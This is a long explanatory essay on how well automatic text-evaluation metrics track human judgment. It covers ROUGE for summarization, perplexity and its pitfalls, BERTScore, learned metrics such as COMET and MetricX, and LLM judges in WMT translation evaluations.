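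A likely reason is that the summaries had become better than the references. Once people prefer a system's summary to the reference, making it more like the reference no longer improves it. The problem was worse in the news data, where Stiennon's labelers gave the CNN and Daily Mail references 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. The opening sentences were longer, but they still scored slightly higher after a correction for length. The researchers then examined 20 references that had scored far below the opening sentences. Thirteen left out a key point, often because the highlights used as references assume that the reader has seen the headline, and ten contained information that was not in the article.

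On news articles, ROUGE and human judges both rated models trained on preferences for Reddit summaries above ordinary models trained on Reddit. But models trained on the news references had learned the highlights' style, and ROUGE gave them much higher scores.

Better reference summaries can restore some of ROUGE's agreement with human ratings. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues of human ratings of summaries by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. ROUGE-L correlated better with ratings of faithfulness to the article when freelance writers' summaries replaced the original references.

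### Did the old validation cover the new systems?

For years, researchers tested summarization metrics on human ratings that DUC's successor, the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), collected in 2008 and 2009. Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, pointed out that newer systems scored higher than most of the summaries in those data. Nobody had human ratings for the higher range, so Peyrard checked whether the metrics at least agreed with one another there.

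Peyrard used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and selects candidates, to produce about 160,000 summaries that ranged from random to nearly optimal on one of five metrics. The Kendall's tau between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.53 on the old rated summaries but −0.19 on the top summaries. At least some of the metrics therefore had to be wrong about the top summaries, but nobody could tell which, because all five had looked about equally good on the old data.

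Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, had a less alarming explanation. They found that the metrics disagreed within any narrow band of scores, presumably because the summaries in it are similar. For the TAC data, the tau between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.69 over the whole range of scores. When they split the range into three equal parts, it was 0.29 in the bottom third, 0.32 in the middle and 0.49 at the top, so this pair disagreed least on the best summaries. Peyrard had also shown that the share of improvements on which all the metrics agree shrinks as summaries get better, but Bhandari and colleagues got the same curve after replacing every score with a random number.

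Peyrard had anticipated the objection about width and noted that the top set covered about as much of the range as the old rated summaries did. However, a summary entered that set by beating a standard baseline on any one metric. This excludes the summaries that every metric scores low, which account for much of the agreement between metrics. The reply is more convincing on this point, though it counts only statistically significant correlations, which may inflate the averages. Agreement between metrics can't show whether they are right. That requires new human ratings, which two groups published in 2020.

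In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020), Bhandari, Gour and colleagues studied 25 of the best systems for summarizing CNN and Daily Mail articles. Eleven were extractive (they copy sentences from the article) and 14 were abstractive (they write new ones). The researchers split each reference summary into short facts, and crowd workers marked which of these they could infer from a system's summary. In one example, about a football match, a system's summary contained 7 of the reference's 13 facts.

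MoverScore, which compares word meanings using a neural language model, and JS-2, which compares the frequencies of word pairs, had been the best metrics on the TAC data. On the new extractive systems, their correlation with the human scores was only about 0.1. ROUGE-2 became the best metric overall. Its correlation also stayed high when only the top extractive or only the top abstractive systems were compared, whereas on the TAC data it had not stayed high among the top systems. Every metric did badly when the top systems were a mixture of both kinds. BLEU had shown the same weakness with translation systems of different kinds.

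The human scores in this study suit ROUGE, however. They measure how many of the reference's facts a summary contains, so a true and important fact that the reference omits earns nothing from the workers either. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, asked experts for broader judgments of 16 systems on 100 articles from the same dataset. The experts rated coherence (whether the sentences form a whole), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency and relevance. Kendall's tau at system level was as follows:

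| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

A tau of 0.07 means that ROUGE-L ordered only about 54% of the pairs of systems as the experts did for coherence, with eleven references per article where the dataset supplies one. The last row measures the length of the passages a summary copies from the article, rather than the summary's quality, and it did about as well as ROUGE-2 without using any reference. Copying helps keep facts straight, so ROUGE-2 may agree with the experts on consistency partly because it favours systems that copy. The translation metric chrF did better than any ROUGE variant on coherence and relevance.

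ROUGE-L, a common training reward, correlates especially weakly with human judgment. Some of the models Fabbri and colleagues collected were trained partly on ROUGE, which might have lowered the correlation. This is a guess, because the published figures don't separate those models from the rest.

Bhandari's and Fabbri's teams studied the same kind of news summaries at about the same time but formed very different impressions of ROUGE-2. They used different statistics, but they also asked people different questions. Bhandari's crowd workers compared each summary's content with a reference, as Lin's judges had 16 years earlier, and ROUGE-2 still correlated well with that kind of judgment.

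### Outside the news

In 2009, Reiter and Belz's *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* tested ROUGE and BLEU on computer-written descriptions of wind changes in weather forecasts. They concluded that the metrics might be useful for judging the quality of the language, though the evidence was weaker than they would have liked, and that they were not useful for judging content. This is nearly the opposite of the situation in news, where ROUGE's validation rested on content and training on it damaged the language. A forecast can share most of its words with the reference and still give the wrong wind direction.

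Reiter and Belz also objected more generally that comparing a text with references measures how closely it matches what writers produce, whereas people who evaluate a text care about its effect on readers. Writers don't always serve readers well. Reiter and Belz cite a 2008 study by Belz and Gatt of short descriptions meant to help someone pick out an object. No automatic metric in the study, including ROUGE, correlated significantly with how quickly or accurately people found the object. The metrics did tend to correlate with one another, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that they were valid.

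Measuring the effect on readers directly is expensive. Reiter's team once spent £75,000 and 20 months finding out whether computer-written letters helped smokers to quit. ROUGE costs almost nothing to run, and researchers applied it well outside the news. Oliva and colleagues list some of the results. In 2008 Liu and Liu found a low correlation between ROUGE and human ratings for summaries of meetings. In 2023 Liguori and colleagues examined metrics for generated code and found that ROUGE-4, a frequent choice for that purpose, failed to show whether the code was correct. Checking for an exact match with the reference worked better.

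According to the same review, word-overlap metrics are still widely used because they are fast and easy to run. Oliva and colleagues consider them most useful when the output is short or has to match the reference closely. They report that language models prompted to act as judges usually agree better with people, but that the correlations are still low to moderate and vary a lot between methods. They advise using several complementary metrics suited to the task rather than looking for a single replacement for ROUGE.

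## When does lower perplexity mean better text?

BLEU and ROUGE score the text that a system writes. Perplexity, in its usual form, measures how well a language model predicts text that people wrote, so researchers can compute it without looking at any of the model's own writing. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability of the N tokens that actually occur:

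PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^¼, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better, and the minimum is 1. A single very unlikely token can raise perplexity sharply. If the third probability were 1/2048, the perplexity would be 16.

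Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss that developers minimize when they train a language model. BLEU and ROUGE became optimization targets only after researchers had validated them, but language models have been optimized for perplexity from the start. Researchers therefore normally compute perplexity on held-out text, which the model did not see in training.

### The Meena chatbot

The best-known evidence that perplexity tracks human judgment comes from Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. At Google, they trained Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, on 40 billion words of social media conversations. Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. A reply such as "I don't know" often makes sense but is rarely specific. The sensibleness and specificity average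 (SSA) is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

The team tested versions of Meena on 1,477 fixed conversation openings, with five workers judging each reply, and also let workers chat freely with each version. The squared correlation between perplexity and SSA was 0.94 on the fixed openings and 0.93 in free conversation. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 and an SSA of 72%, compared with 86% for people. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that lower perplexity might bring a chatbot to the human level, though they did not know whether the trend would continue.

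The description of the experiment shows the versions as points on a graph but does not give their number. The versions were also similar. They all learned from the same conversations and chose their replies in the same way. They differed in number of layers and attention heads, training length, network type, and whether they learned from the text itself or from another model's predictions. Most of these choices affect how well a model learns a task but do not change the task itself. The result is therefore strong evidence about models that differ in these ways, but much weaker evidence about others.

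Even for Meena, changing how the chatbot chose its replies affected their quality without changing the model's perplexity. The chatbot drew 20 candidate replies at random and sent the one with the highest probability. SSA was about 10 points lower with only one candidate, and replies made less sense with 400 candidates than with 20. Different sampling settings and a rule against repetition later raised SSA from 72% to 79%.

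### Can a text be too probable?

If good models give human text a high probability, one might expect the most probable text to be the best. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that it was dull and repetitive. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from that year, continue the openings of web pages in several ways. They then computed the perplexity of the resulting texts under the same model:

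| Source of the text | Perplexity | Share stuck in a repetition loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token each time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search keeps several promising partial texts at each step to find a more probable whole. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from only the most probable ones, which in this experiment together made up 95% of the probability. Its text came closest to human text in perplexity, and Holtzman and colleagues argued that the goal should be to match human perplexity rather than to get the lowest possible score.

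They also found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, so the model keeps repeating it. People, by contrast, avoid stating the obvious and keep returning to less predictable words.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, found that lower perplexity went with better ratings only down to a point. They had 146 crowd workers rate 100 continuations on a five-point scale, each 30 tokens long and written by the same GPT-2 model. Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58, then fell. If these are natural logarithms, −58 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.9. One continuation with a log probability of −14, or a perplexity of about 1.6, repeated its prompt about the Atlanta Falcons. A reasonable one had a log probability of −74, or a perplexity of 11.8, which is close to that of human text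 in the table.

Fewer than 0.5% of random samples were more probable than the turning point, so someone who reads only random samples will hardly ever see the decline. It appears when a search selects the most probable text.

Zhang and colleagues then built a sampler that favoured probable texts but discarded any beyond the turning point. It did worse than every other method they tested. In another experiment, workers compared pairs of equally probable continuations and clearly preferred those from one common sampling method to those drawn directly from the model. Probability evidently doesn't capture everything people notice in a text, even where probability and human judgments of quality generally rise together.

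### Why both findings can be true

Adiwardana and colleagues compared several models on the same human text, while Holtzman's and Zhang's teams compared several texts under the same model. A model gets a low perplexity on human text by giving high probability to what people write. That score hardly depends on whether the other text the model gives high probability to is good.

A model can have low perplexity even when much of its output is bad. Suppose a good model is changed to toss a coin before each text and write gibberish if the coin lands heads. Half of its output is now worthless, but the probability it gives to any human text has fallen by at most half. Over 200 tokens, this raises the perplexity by at most 0.35%, for example from 12.38 to 12.42. Meena's versions had no such flaw, because the same training on the same data had produced them all. Earlier work on topic models, which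 sort the words of a collection into themes, had also found that models with better held-out likelihood could be harder for people to interpret.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, express the difference mathematically. Let P be the distribution of human text, G the distribution of texts from some generator, and R the model that does the scoring. For texts of L tokens:

log PPL of human text = (1/L) · [ H(P) + KL(P‖R) ]

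log PPL of generated text = (1/L) · [ H(G) + KL(G‖R) ]

H is entropy, which measures how varied the texts are, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The entropy of human text, H(P), is the same whichever model scores it, so a lower perplexity on human text can only mean a closer fit. H(G) depends on the generator, which can therefore lower its perplexity by writing less varied text. A generator gets the lowest possible perplexity by always writing the text the scorer gives the highest probability.

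### Perplexity as a score for generated text

Researchers use perplexity to score generated text, especially from diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. They usually can't compute the probability that such a model assigns to human text, so they use GPT-2 Large to compute the perplexity of the model's output instead.

Franca and Tong tested the use of perplexity to judge generated text with a generator that only cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages. Its text begins ", the. to of and a in" and is the same every time. It got a perplexity of 19.6, while twelve trained generators ranged from 19.3 to 110.5 and real web text got 17.1. The cycling generator also had the highest variety of tokens within each text, a measure commonly reported alongside perplexity as a safeguard.

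Franca and Tong also asked nine people to compare short openings from the twelve trained generators and from real text. Across the trained generators, their published figures give a rank correlation of 0.66 between perplexity and the human ratings, almost the same as the 0.67 for the LLM judge they recommend instead. Most of the disagreement comes from one generator, CoBit-M, which had the best perplexity of the twelve but ranked ninth with people. Its texts were unusually similar to one another. Without it, the correlation is 0.89. These figures are rough because they rest on 300 comparisons, but they suggest that perplexity ranks ordinary generators reasonably well and fails badly on those that score well by being predictable.

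Lower perplexity does not always mean better text, even with a newer scoring model. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used OLMo2-13B, and among its examples, a repetitive text and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities. A well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. *Look It Up* (2026) presents a watermarking method that hides a detectable signal in a model's text. The watermark raised median perplexity from 4.22 to 9.58, as expected of a method that steers the model away from its most probable tokens. The paper includes the figure "only because it is customary" and relies on other measures of quality.

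### Different tokenizers

Two models' perplexities are comparable only if they split text into tokens the same way. Suppose a second model divides the four-token text from the first example into eight smaller tokens and also gives the whole text a probability of 1/256. Its perplexity is 256^⅛, or 2, which is half the first model's score, although both models predicted the text equally well.

The usual remedy is bits per byte, which divides the total negative log₂ probability by the length of the text in bytes. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) calls this measure directly comparable, since the number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, disagree. They consider untrained models that give each of the V tokens in their vocabulary the same probability, so that:

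bits per byte = tokens per byte × log₂ V

A larger vocabulary splits text into fewer tokens, but a model that has learned nothing needs more bits for each one, and the two effects do not cancel out. On English web text, such a model has its lowest bits per byte with a vocabulary of about 24,000, so two models that have learned nothing can score differently. This is a fair objection to calling the measure neutral. Bits per byte still gives equal scores for equal predictions, as Schaeffer and Koyejo acknowledge, so it remains a sound way to compare how well models predict text.

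A model that predicts text better may not be more useful. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 versions of a network that other researchers had trained on the same documents, each with a different tokenizer. If bits per byte predicted task performance well, its correlation with task scores would be close to −1. It was +0.02 for a grammar test, −0.22 and −0.28 for two programming tests, and −0.30 for mathematics problems. Noise accounts for some of the weakness, because the scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as between repeated runs. But the grammar scores were the least noisy and had the weakest correlation.

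The link between perplexity and benchmark accuracy also depends on how the benchmark is scored. On a multiple-choice test, bits per byte partly measures how well the model predicts that the answer will be one of the options, which doesn't affect which option it picks. Most of the difference between tokenizers came from this part of the measure. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between perplexity and accuracy on HellaSwag, where a model chooses among whole sentence endings by their probability, but only 0.20 on BoolQ, where the answer is a single token. Some of the published agreement between perplexity and ability therefore comes from how the tests are scored.

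### Fine-tuning and chat

Larger models tend to have lower perplexity and to do better after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use). In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested whether perplexity still predicts performance after fine-tuning when model size is held constant. They made 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned them, and compared all 1,225 pairs. The variant with lower perplexity did better in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the type of task, which is worse than chance.

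These variants were closely related, like Meena's, but their training data and objectives differed. Some were trained to predict the next token and others to fill in missing passages. Ordinary perplexity favours models trained on next-token prediction, whether or not that training prepared them best. When Zeng and colleagues computed perplexity on missing passages instead, it identified the better variant in 61% to 70% of pairs. They judged variants by their scores on reasoning and question-answering tasks, so the study does not show how people would have rated the models' writing.

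When a model is trained for chat, its text can even improve as its perplexity rises. In *LIMA* (2023), a study of fine-tuning on a small set of examples, perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose during training while the model's replies got better, according to ratings by ChatGPT. The researchers therefore chose the final version by hand rather than by perplexity. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found a similar trade-off in models trained on human preferences, which write better long answers but are worse at predicting arbitrary documents. They suggest that such models plan their answers around certain stock phrases, which makes documents without those phrases harder to predict.

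Perplexity penalizes a system for departing from ordinary human text, even when people prefer the result, just as ROUGE penalized summarizers trained on human preferences.

### Long documents

Perplexity is an average, so errors on a few important tokens may barely change it when thousands of others are easy to predict. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), perplexity predicts performance well on short texts but much less well on long ones. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) compared LLaMA2, which can read only 4,096 tokens at a time, with models built for long texts and found similar perplexities, presumably because the nearest few thousand tokens are enough to predict most words.

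LongPPL, a variant of perplexity by Fang and colleagues, counts only the tokens that depend on distant text. A reference model predicts each token twice, once with the full document and once with only the nearby part, and LongPPL keeps the tokens that are easy to predict with the full document and much harder without it. In the long government reports used by *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), these tokens were 1.42% of the total. If a model's probability for each of them fell to a tenth of its previous value, its ordinary perplexity would rise by only about 3%. The 2025 survey reports that LongPPL correlates robustly with performance on long texts. But *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) found little correlation between ordinary loss and long-context ability, even when the loss came from training on long texts.

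Even when it is computed over fewer tokens, perplexity mixes accuracy with confidence. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that chooses between two options with the same confidence every time. Suppose one such model is right 80% of the time and always 99% confident, while another is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident. Their perplexities are about 2.5 and 1.8, so anyone who chose the model with lower perplexity would get the less accurate one.

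## Do metrics built on language models hold up better?

BLEU and ROUGE give no credit for a correct synonym because they compare only words. Newer metrics use neural language models to compare meanings, and some also learn from human ratings. They have usually agreed with human judgments better than BLEU has on the kinds of text and language they were trained on. This advantage shrinks or disappears on unfamiliar languages and subjects, and in 2025 BLEU beat several of the newer metrics in the main WMT comparison.

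### BERTScore

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "left" gets a different vector in "turn left" than in "the guests left". BERTScore, from 2020, uses these vectors, called contextual embeddings, to compare a translation with a reference. It computes the cosine similarity between every token in one text and every token in the other. The similarity is close to 1 if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. BERTScore then matches each token with the most similar one in the other text. This matching is called greedy because each token gets its best match, even one that is already matched to another token.

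Suppose the reference is "ministers left early", the translation is "the ministers departed early", and the similarities are as follows:

| Reference | the | ministers | departed | early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ministers | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| left | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| early | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Recall is the average of the best match for each reference token, here (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.90. Precision is the same average for the translation's tokens, (0.30 + 0.95 + 0.85 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.75. BERTScore usually means the F1 score, which combines them:

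F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.82

BLEU would give this translation a score of zero because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. But words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors even if they mean opposite things, so "ministers arrived early" would probably get a good BERTScore too. YiSi-1, which topped WMT25's segment-level ranking, works much like BERTScore but gives rare words more weight.

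Metrics built on language models added surprisingly little to the older ones and mostly repeated what those already measured. Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, collected 270,000 scores from nine datasets for translation, summarization, dialogue and image description. Each time a new metric appeared, they trained a model to predict human ratings from all the metrics available by then. The model's agreement with human ratings improved only slightly from BLEU in 2002 to BERTScore in 2020, and its Kendall's tau on held-out data rarely exceeded 0.4. On average, two automatic metrics ordered 20% of system pairs differently, while a metric and a human rating ordered 35% differently.

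The "glass ceiling" applies only to metrics up to BERTScore, because Colombo and colleagues did not test BLEURT, COMET or LLM judges. Their graph also does not show any metric losing validity, since the human ratings stay the same throughout. They also found that human ratings of one quality, such as readability, predicted ratings of another better than the automatic metrics did. They suggest this is because good systems tend to be good at everything. It may also be because the same people often gave both ratings, as the experts in SummEval did, so both reflect those people's rating habits.

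### Metrics trained on human ratings

BLEURT, COMET and MetricX start from a language model and train it further to predict human scores. If sᵢ is the human score for translation i and ŝᵢ is the model's prediction, training typically reduces the average squared error:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)²

A metric trained this way can learn which errors raters consider serious, whereas BERTScore judges a mismatch only by how similar the tokens' vectors are. The main differences between these metrics are in what they read and which ratings they learned from:

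| Metric | Texts it reads | Ratings it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | Translation and reference | Direct assessments from 2015–2019, plus synthetic examples |
| COMET-22 | Source, translation and reference | Direct assessments from 2017–2019, plus another set of ratings |
| COMETKiwi | Source and translation | The same as COMET-22 |
| MetricX-25 | Source and translation, with a reference in some versions | Direct assessments and MQM scores from 2015–2023 |

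BLEURT feeds both texts into the network together. COMET turns each text into a vector separately and computes a score from the vectors. MetricX-25 is built on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 language model, and its input specifies which kind of human score to predict.

MetricX did best against bilingual raters at WMT22, but most of the systems then were older kinds of neural network. Two years later, large language models had become serious translators, and Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, tested whether the metrics could still judge the output. Professional translators and trained raters marked errors in three language pairs. These are the metrics' average scores over six tasks, at system and segment level:

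| Metric | Type | Average |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24-Hybrid | Trained on ratings | 0.721 |
| XCOMET | Trained on ratings | 0.719 |
| GEMBA-ESA | LLM judge | 0.711 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | 0.688 |
| BLEURT-20 | Trained on ratings | 0.686 |
| Sentinel that reads only the translation | Trained on ratings | 0.650 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings | 0.617 |
| chrF | Characters | 0.608 |
| BLEU | Words | 0.589 |

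COMET-22 and BLEURT-20 were trained on WMT ratings from 2019 or earlier, yet they clearly beat BLEU on translations from 2024. This is good evidence that a learned metric can still work on systems newer than those it was trained on. BERTScore, however, did worse than a sentinel metric that was given neither the source nor the reference. The sentinel was also trained on WMT ratings, so some of the learned metrics' lead may reflect WMT raters' preferences rather than any comparison of the translation with the source or reference.

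### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no extra training. GEMBA, introduced in 2023, prompts a general-purpose language model to score a translation against its source, for example from 0 to 100. Some versions also prompt the model to mark errors, as human raters do under MQM or ESA. The WMT25 organisers used one prompt of this kind with twelve models and gave them no examples of scored translations.

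Human ratings still influence a judge when its developers use them to choose the prompt. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe how they built a judge for WMT26. They tried six prompting strategies on rated English–Chinese and English–German translations, dropped those that did no better than COMETKiwi and XCOMET, and refined the rest. In the final prompt, they ask OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to score each segment without listing errors or giving reasons.

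Garland and Berger had no ratings for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, so they took 2,000 segments in that language and damaged half of them by adding and removing words, changing punctuation and inserting source text. They acknowledge that this is far from a real test set. A judge could spot all of that damage and still fail to notice when a fluent translation has the wrong meaning.

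Published results for LLM judges vary widely. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34. The two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.53, so using one model to check the other would have made both seem more reliable than they were.

*M-GATE* (2026) reports a much better result for a translation benchmark whose developers were validating their own judges. The average of three judges correlated at 0.78 with the average of three people. The paper calls this at least as high as agreement among the people themselves, who correlated at about 0.71. But 0.71 is the correlation between single raters, and averages are less noisy. If the raters' errors are independent, two panels of three people would be expected to correlate at:

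3 × 0.71 / (1 + 2 × 0.71) ≈ 0.88

By that standard the judges agree well with people, but not as well as another three people would. They also receive only English text that a model has translated into another language and back, so they can miss errors that disappear when the text is translated back into English.

### Unfamiliar subjects and languages

Most translation metrics are developed on WMT data, so a good WMT result may not carry over to other texts. This is hard to test, because studies of new subjects often change the systems and raters too. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) kept both the same. For each of three language pairs, the same annotators marked errors in the same six systems' translations of news and of texts from two technical fields that the metrics had not been developed on.

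The metrics reached segment-level agreement of up to 0.69 in the new fields, but they looked worse once Schmidt and colleagues accounted for differences between annotators. Averaging several people's annotations raised agreement between humans by up to 0.11. On chemical texts, human agreement was 0.96, while the metrics reached only 0.78 to 0.83. The researchers therefore recommend comparing a metric's agreement with humans to the agreement among humans.

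Languages with few human ratings are a harder test. Li, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions on the SSA-MTE African Challenge*, compared metrics with human scores for 12,768 news translations into eleven African languages. Of the 18 metrics in the main comparison, including two sentinels, 11 had an average Spearman correlation (a correlation of ranks) below 0.4:

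| Metric | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| SSA-COMET, trained on ratings for these languages | 0.630 |
| AfriCOMET, built on a model of African languages | 0.552 |
| chrF | 0.506 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.467 |
| BERTScore | 0.425 |
| BLEU | 0.389 |
| COMET-22 | 0.363 |

COMET-22 did worse than BLEU, and even MetricX-25 did worse than chrF, which only counts matching character sequences. Only one person rated each translation, so noise must account for some of the low correlations, but not all, because SSA-COMET reached 0.630 on the same ratings. SSA-COMET uses the same design and underlying model as AfriCOMET, so its gain over AfriCOMET comes from training on additional ratings. Some of that gain may reflect how the project's raters tend to score, since the training and test ratings came from the same project.

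Even if a metric works within each language, its scores may not be comparable across languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) built translations of matching quality in several languages and found that nine metrics scored some languages higher than others. Averaging a system's scores over languages can therefore give a different result from human judgment.

Metrics also struggle when a good translation has to depart from the source. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) tested English translations of Russian memes, some of which a system had produced using an analysis of the meme. A human judge preferred the translations made with the analysis, but three neural metrics tended to rank them among the worst and the unaided ones among the best, apparently because these metrics give higher scores to wording close to the source. An LLM judge did not agree with the human either, but it scored the whole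 text, while the human rated only the meme passages.

In *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, Wang and Di (2026) had eight language models translate 500 passages of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* into Japanese. Common metrics had trouble ranking the models and could not distinguish better from worse translations of single passages. The human ratings depended on the rater's native culture and expertise, so they were not a firm standard either.

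### Which metrics work best now?

WMT25 produced a very different ranking from WMT24. These are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
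| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel that reads only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

LLM judges ranked highest at system level. At segment level, the top three metrics were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which compare the translation with a reference without training on human ratings. COMET-22 and MetricX-25 ranked below BLEU at both levels. When Lavie and colleagues excluded the systems likely to have been tuned to metrics, COMET-22 rose only to 0.770 at system level, about the same as BLEU.

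The judges' poor segment-level results may come more from ties than from bad judgment. The segment score is pairwise accuracy over translations of the same text, and a metric's tie counts as correct only if the rater also gave a tie. The source-only sentinel gives all translations of a text the same score, so its 0.193 means raters tied on about 19% of pairs. A metric that ordered pairs at random, without ties, would get about 0.40. Claude 4 did worse than that, yet it ranked whole systems very well. It probably gave many translations the same score rather than preferring the worse ones.

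Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain why the ranking changed. They point out that the organisers had chosen difficult texts, that the segments were paragraphs rather than sentences, and that the languages and the quality of the translations varied more than before. These changes would hurt metrics that had learned from easier texts in fewer languages.

Reference-based metrics also need good references. YiSi-1, chrF, BLEU and BERTScore all did about 0.15 worse at system level on three language pairs with poor references than on five with good ones. COMET-22 did only 0.04 worse. Some judges that never saw a reference did up to 0.20 better on the pairs with poor references, so the two groups of language pairs must differ in other ways too.

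No metric reliably spotted the very worst translations, those that people scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human rater found them with an F1 score of 86%, compared with 73% for Claude 4, 42% for COMET-22 and 18% for BLEU. For Egyptian Arabic, the second rater got 98% and Claude 4 got 77%, barely above the source-only sentinel's 76%. So many Egyptian Arabic translations scored below 10 that flagging every translation would have done about as well as Claude 4.

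*North Small Translate*, a study by the AI company Cohere (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), supports LLM judges more clearly. It measured the same kind of segment-level accuracy as WMT25, using 24,000 segments in ten languages rated by Cohere's own annotators. GPT-5.4 with a GEMBA prompt ordered 50.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 44.9% for XCOMET and 43.7% for spBLEU, a version of BLEU that compares pieces of words. Asking GPT-5.4 about fluency and accuracy separately raised its figure to 51.0%.

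Kocmi and colleagues say that this confirms the WMT25 findings, but it confirms only the system-level result. At WMT25, spBLEU beat all twelve general-purpose judges at segment level. GPT-5.4 is newer than any of those judges, which may explain why the segment-level results differ. The study also left out chrF and YiSi-1, the strongest segment-level metrics at WMT25. Cohere was choosing a metric for developing its own translation model, and Kocmi is one of GEMBA's creators.

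The WMT26 results point the same way as Cohere's. Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduces some of them for eight translation directions, alongside its own metric, TransRubric:

| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| TransRubric (Tencent) | 0.920 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
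| GEMBA-poly, using Llama 3.3 70B | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |

The best LLM judges now lead at both levels. But *Hy-MT3* shows GEMBA-poly behind chrF at both levels, even though it states that all the LLM-based metrics clearly beat conventional ones such as chrF. The choice of model evidently matters as much as whether to use a judge.

These figures do not show how much the judges improved in a year. chrF's formula did not change, yet its system-level score rose from 0.789 to 0.890, so the test must have changed. WMT26 used contrastive ESA for the first time, and Garland and Berger warned before the results that nobody knew what effect this would have. The segment-level statistic is also new. It correlates differences in score instead of counting correctly ordered pairs, so it probably penalizes ties less, which would help the judges.

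In TransRubric, a language model checks a translation against a list of criteria and marks each error. Tencent uses TransRubric to score its own translation models, so it was validating the metric for its own use. At WMT26, TransRubric used Gemini 3.6 Flash, and its average over the two levels was only 0.002 higher than the plain Gemini judge's. Tencent scores its own models with a different version, which averages the judgments of two other language models and often uses a reference translation.

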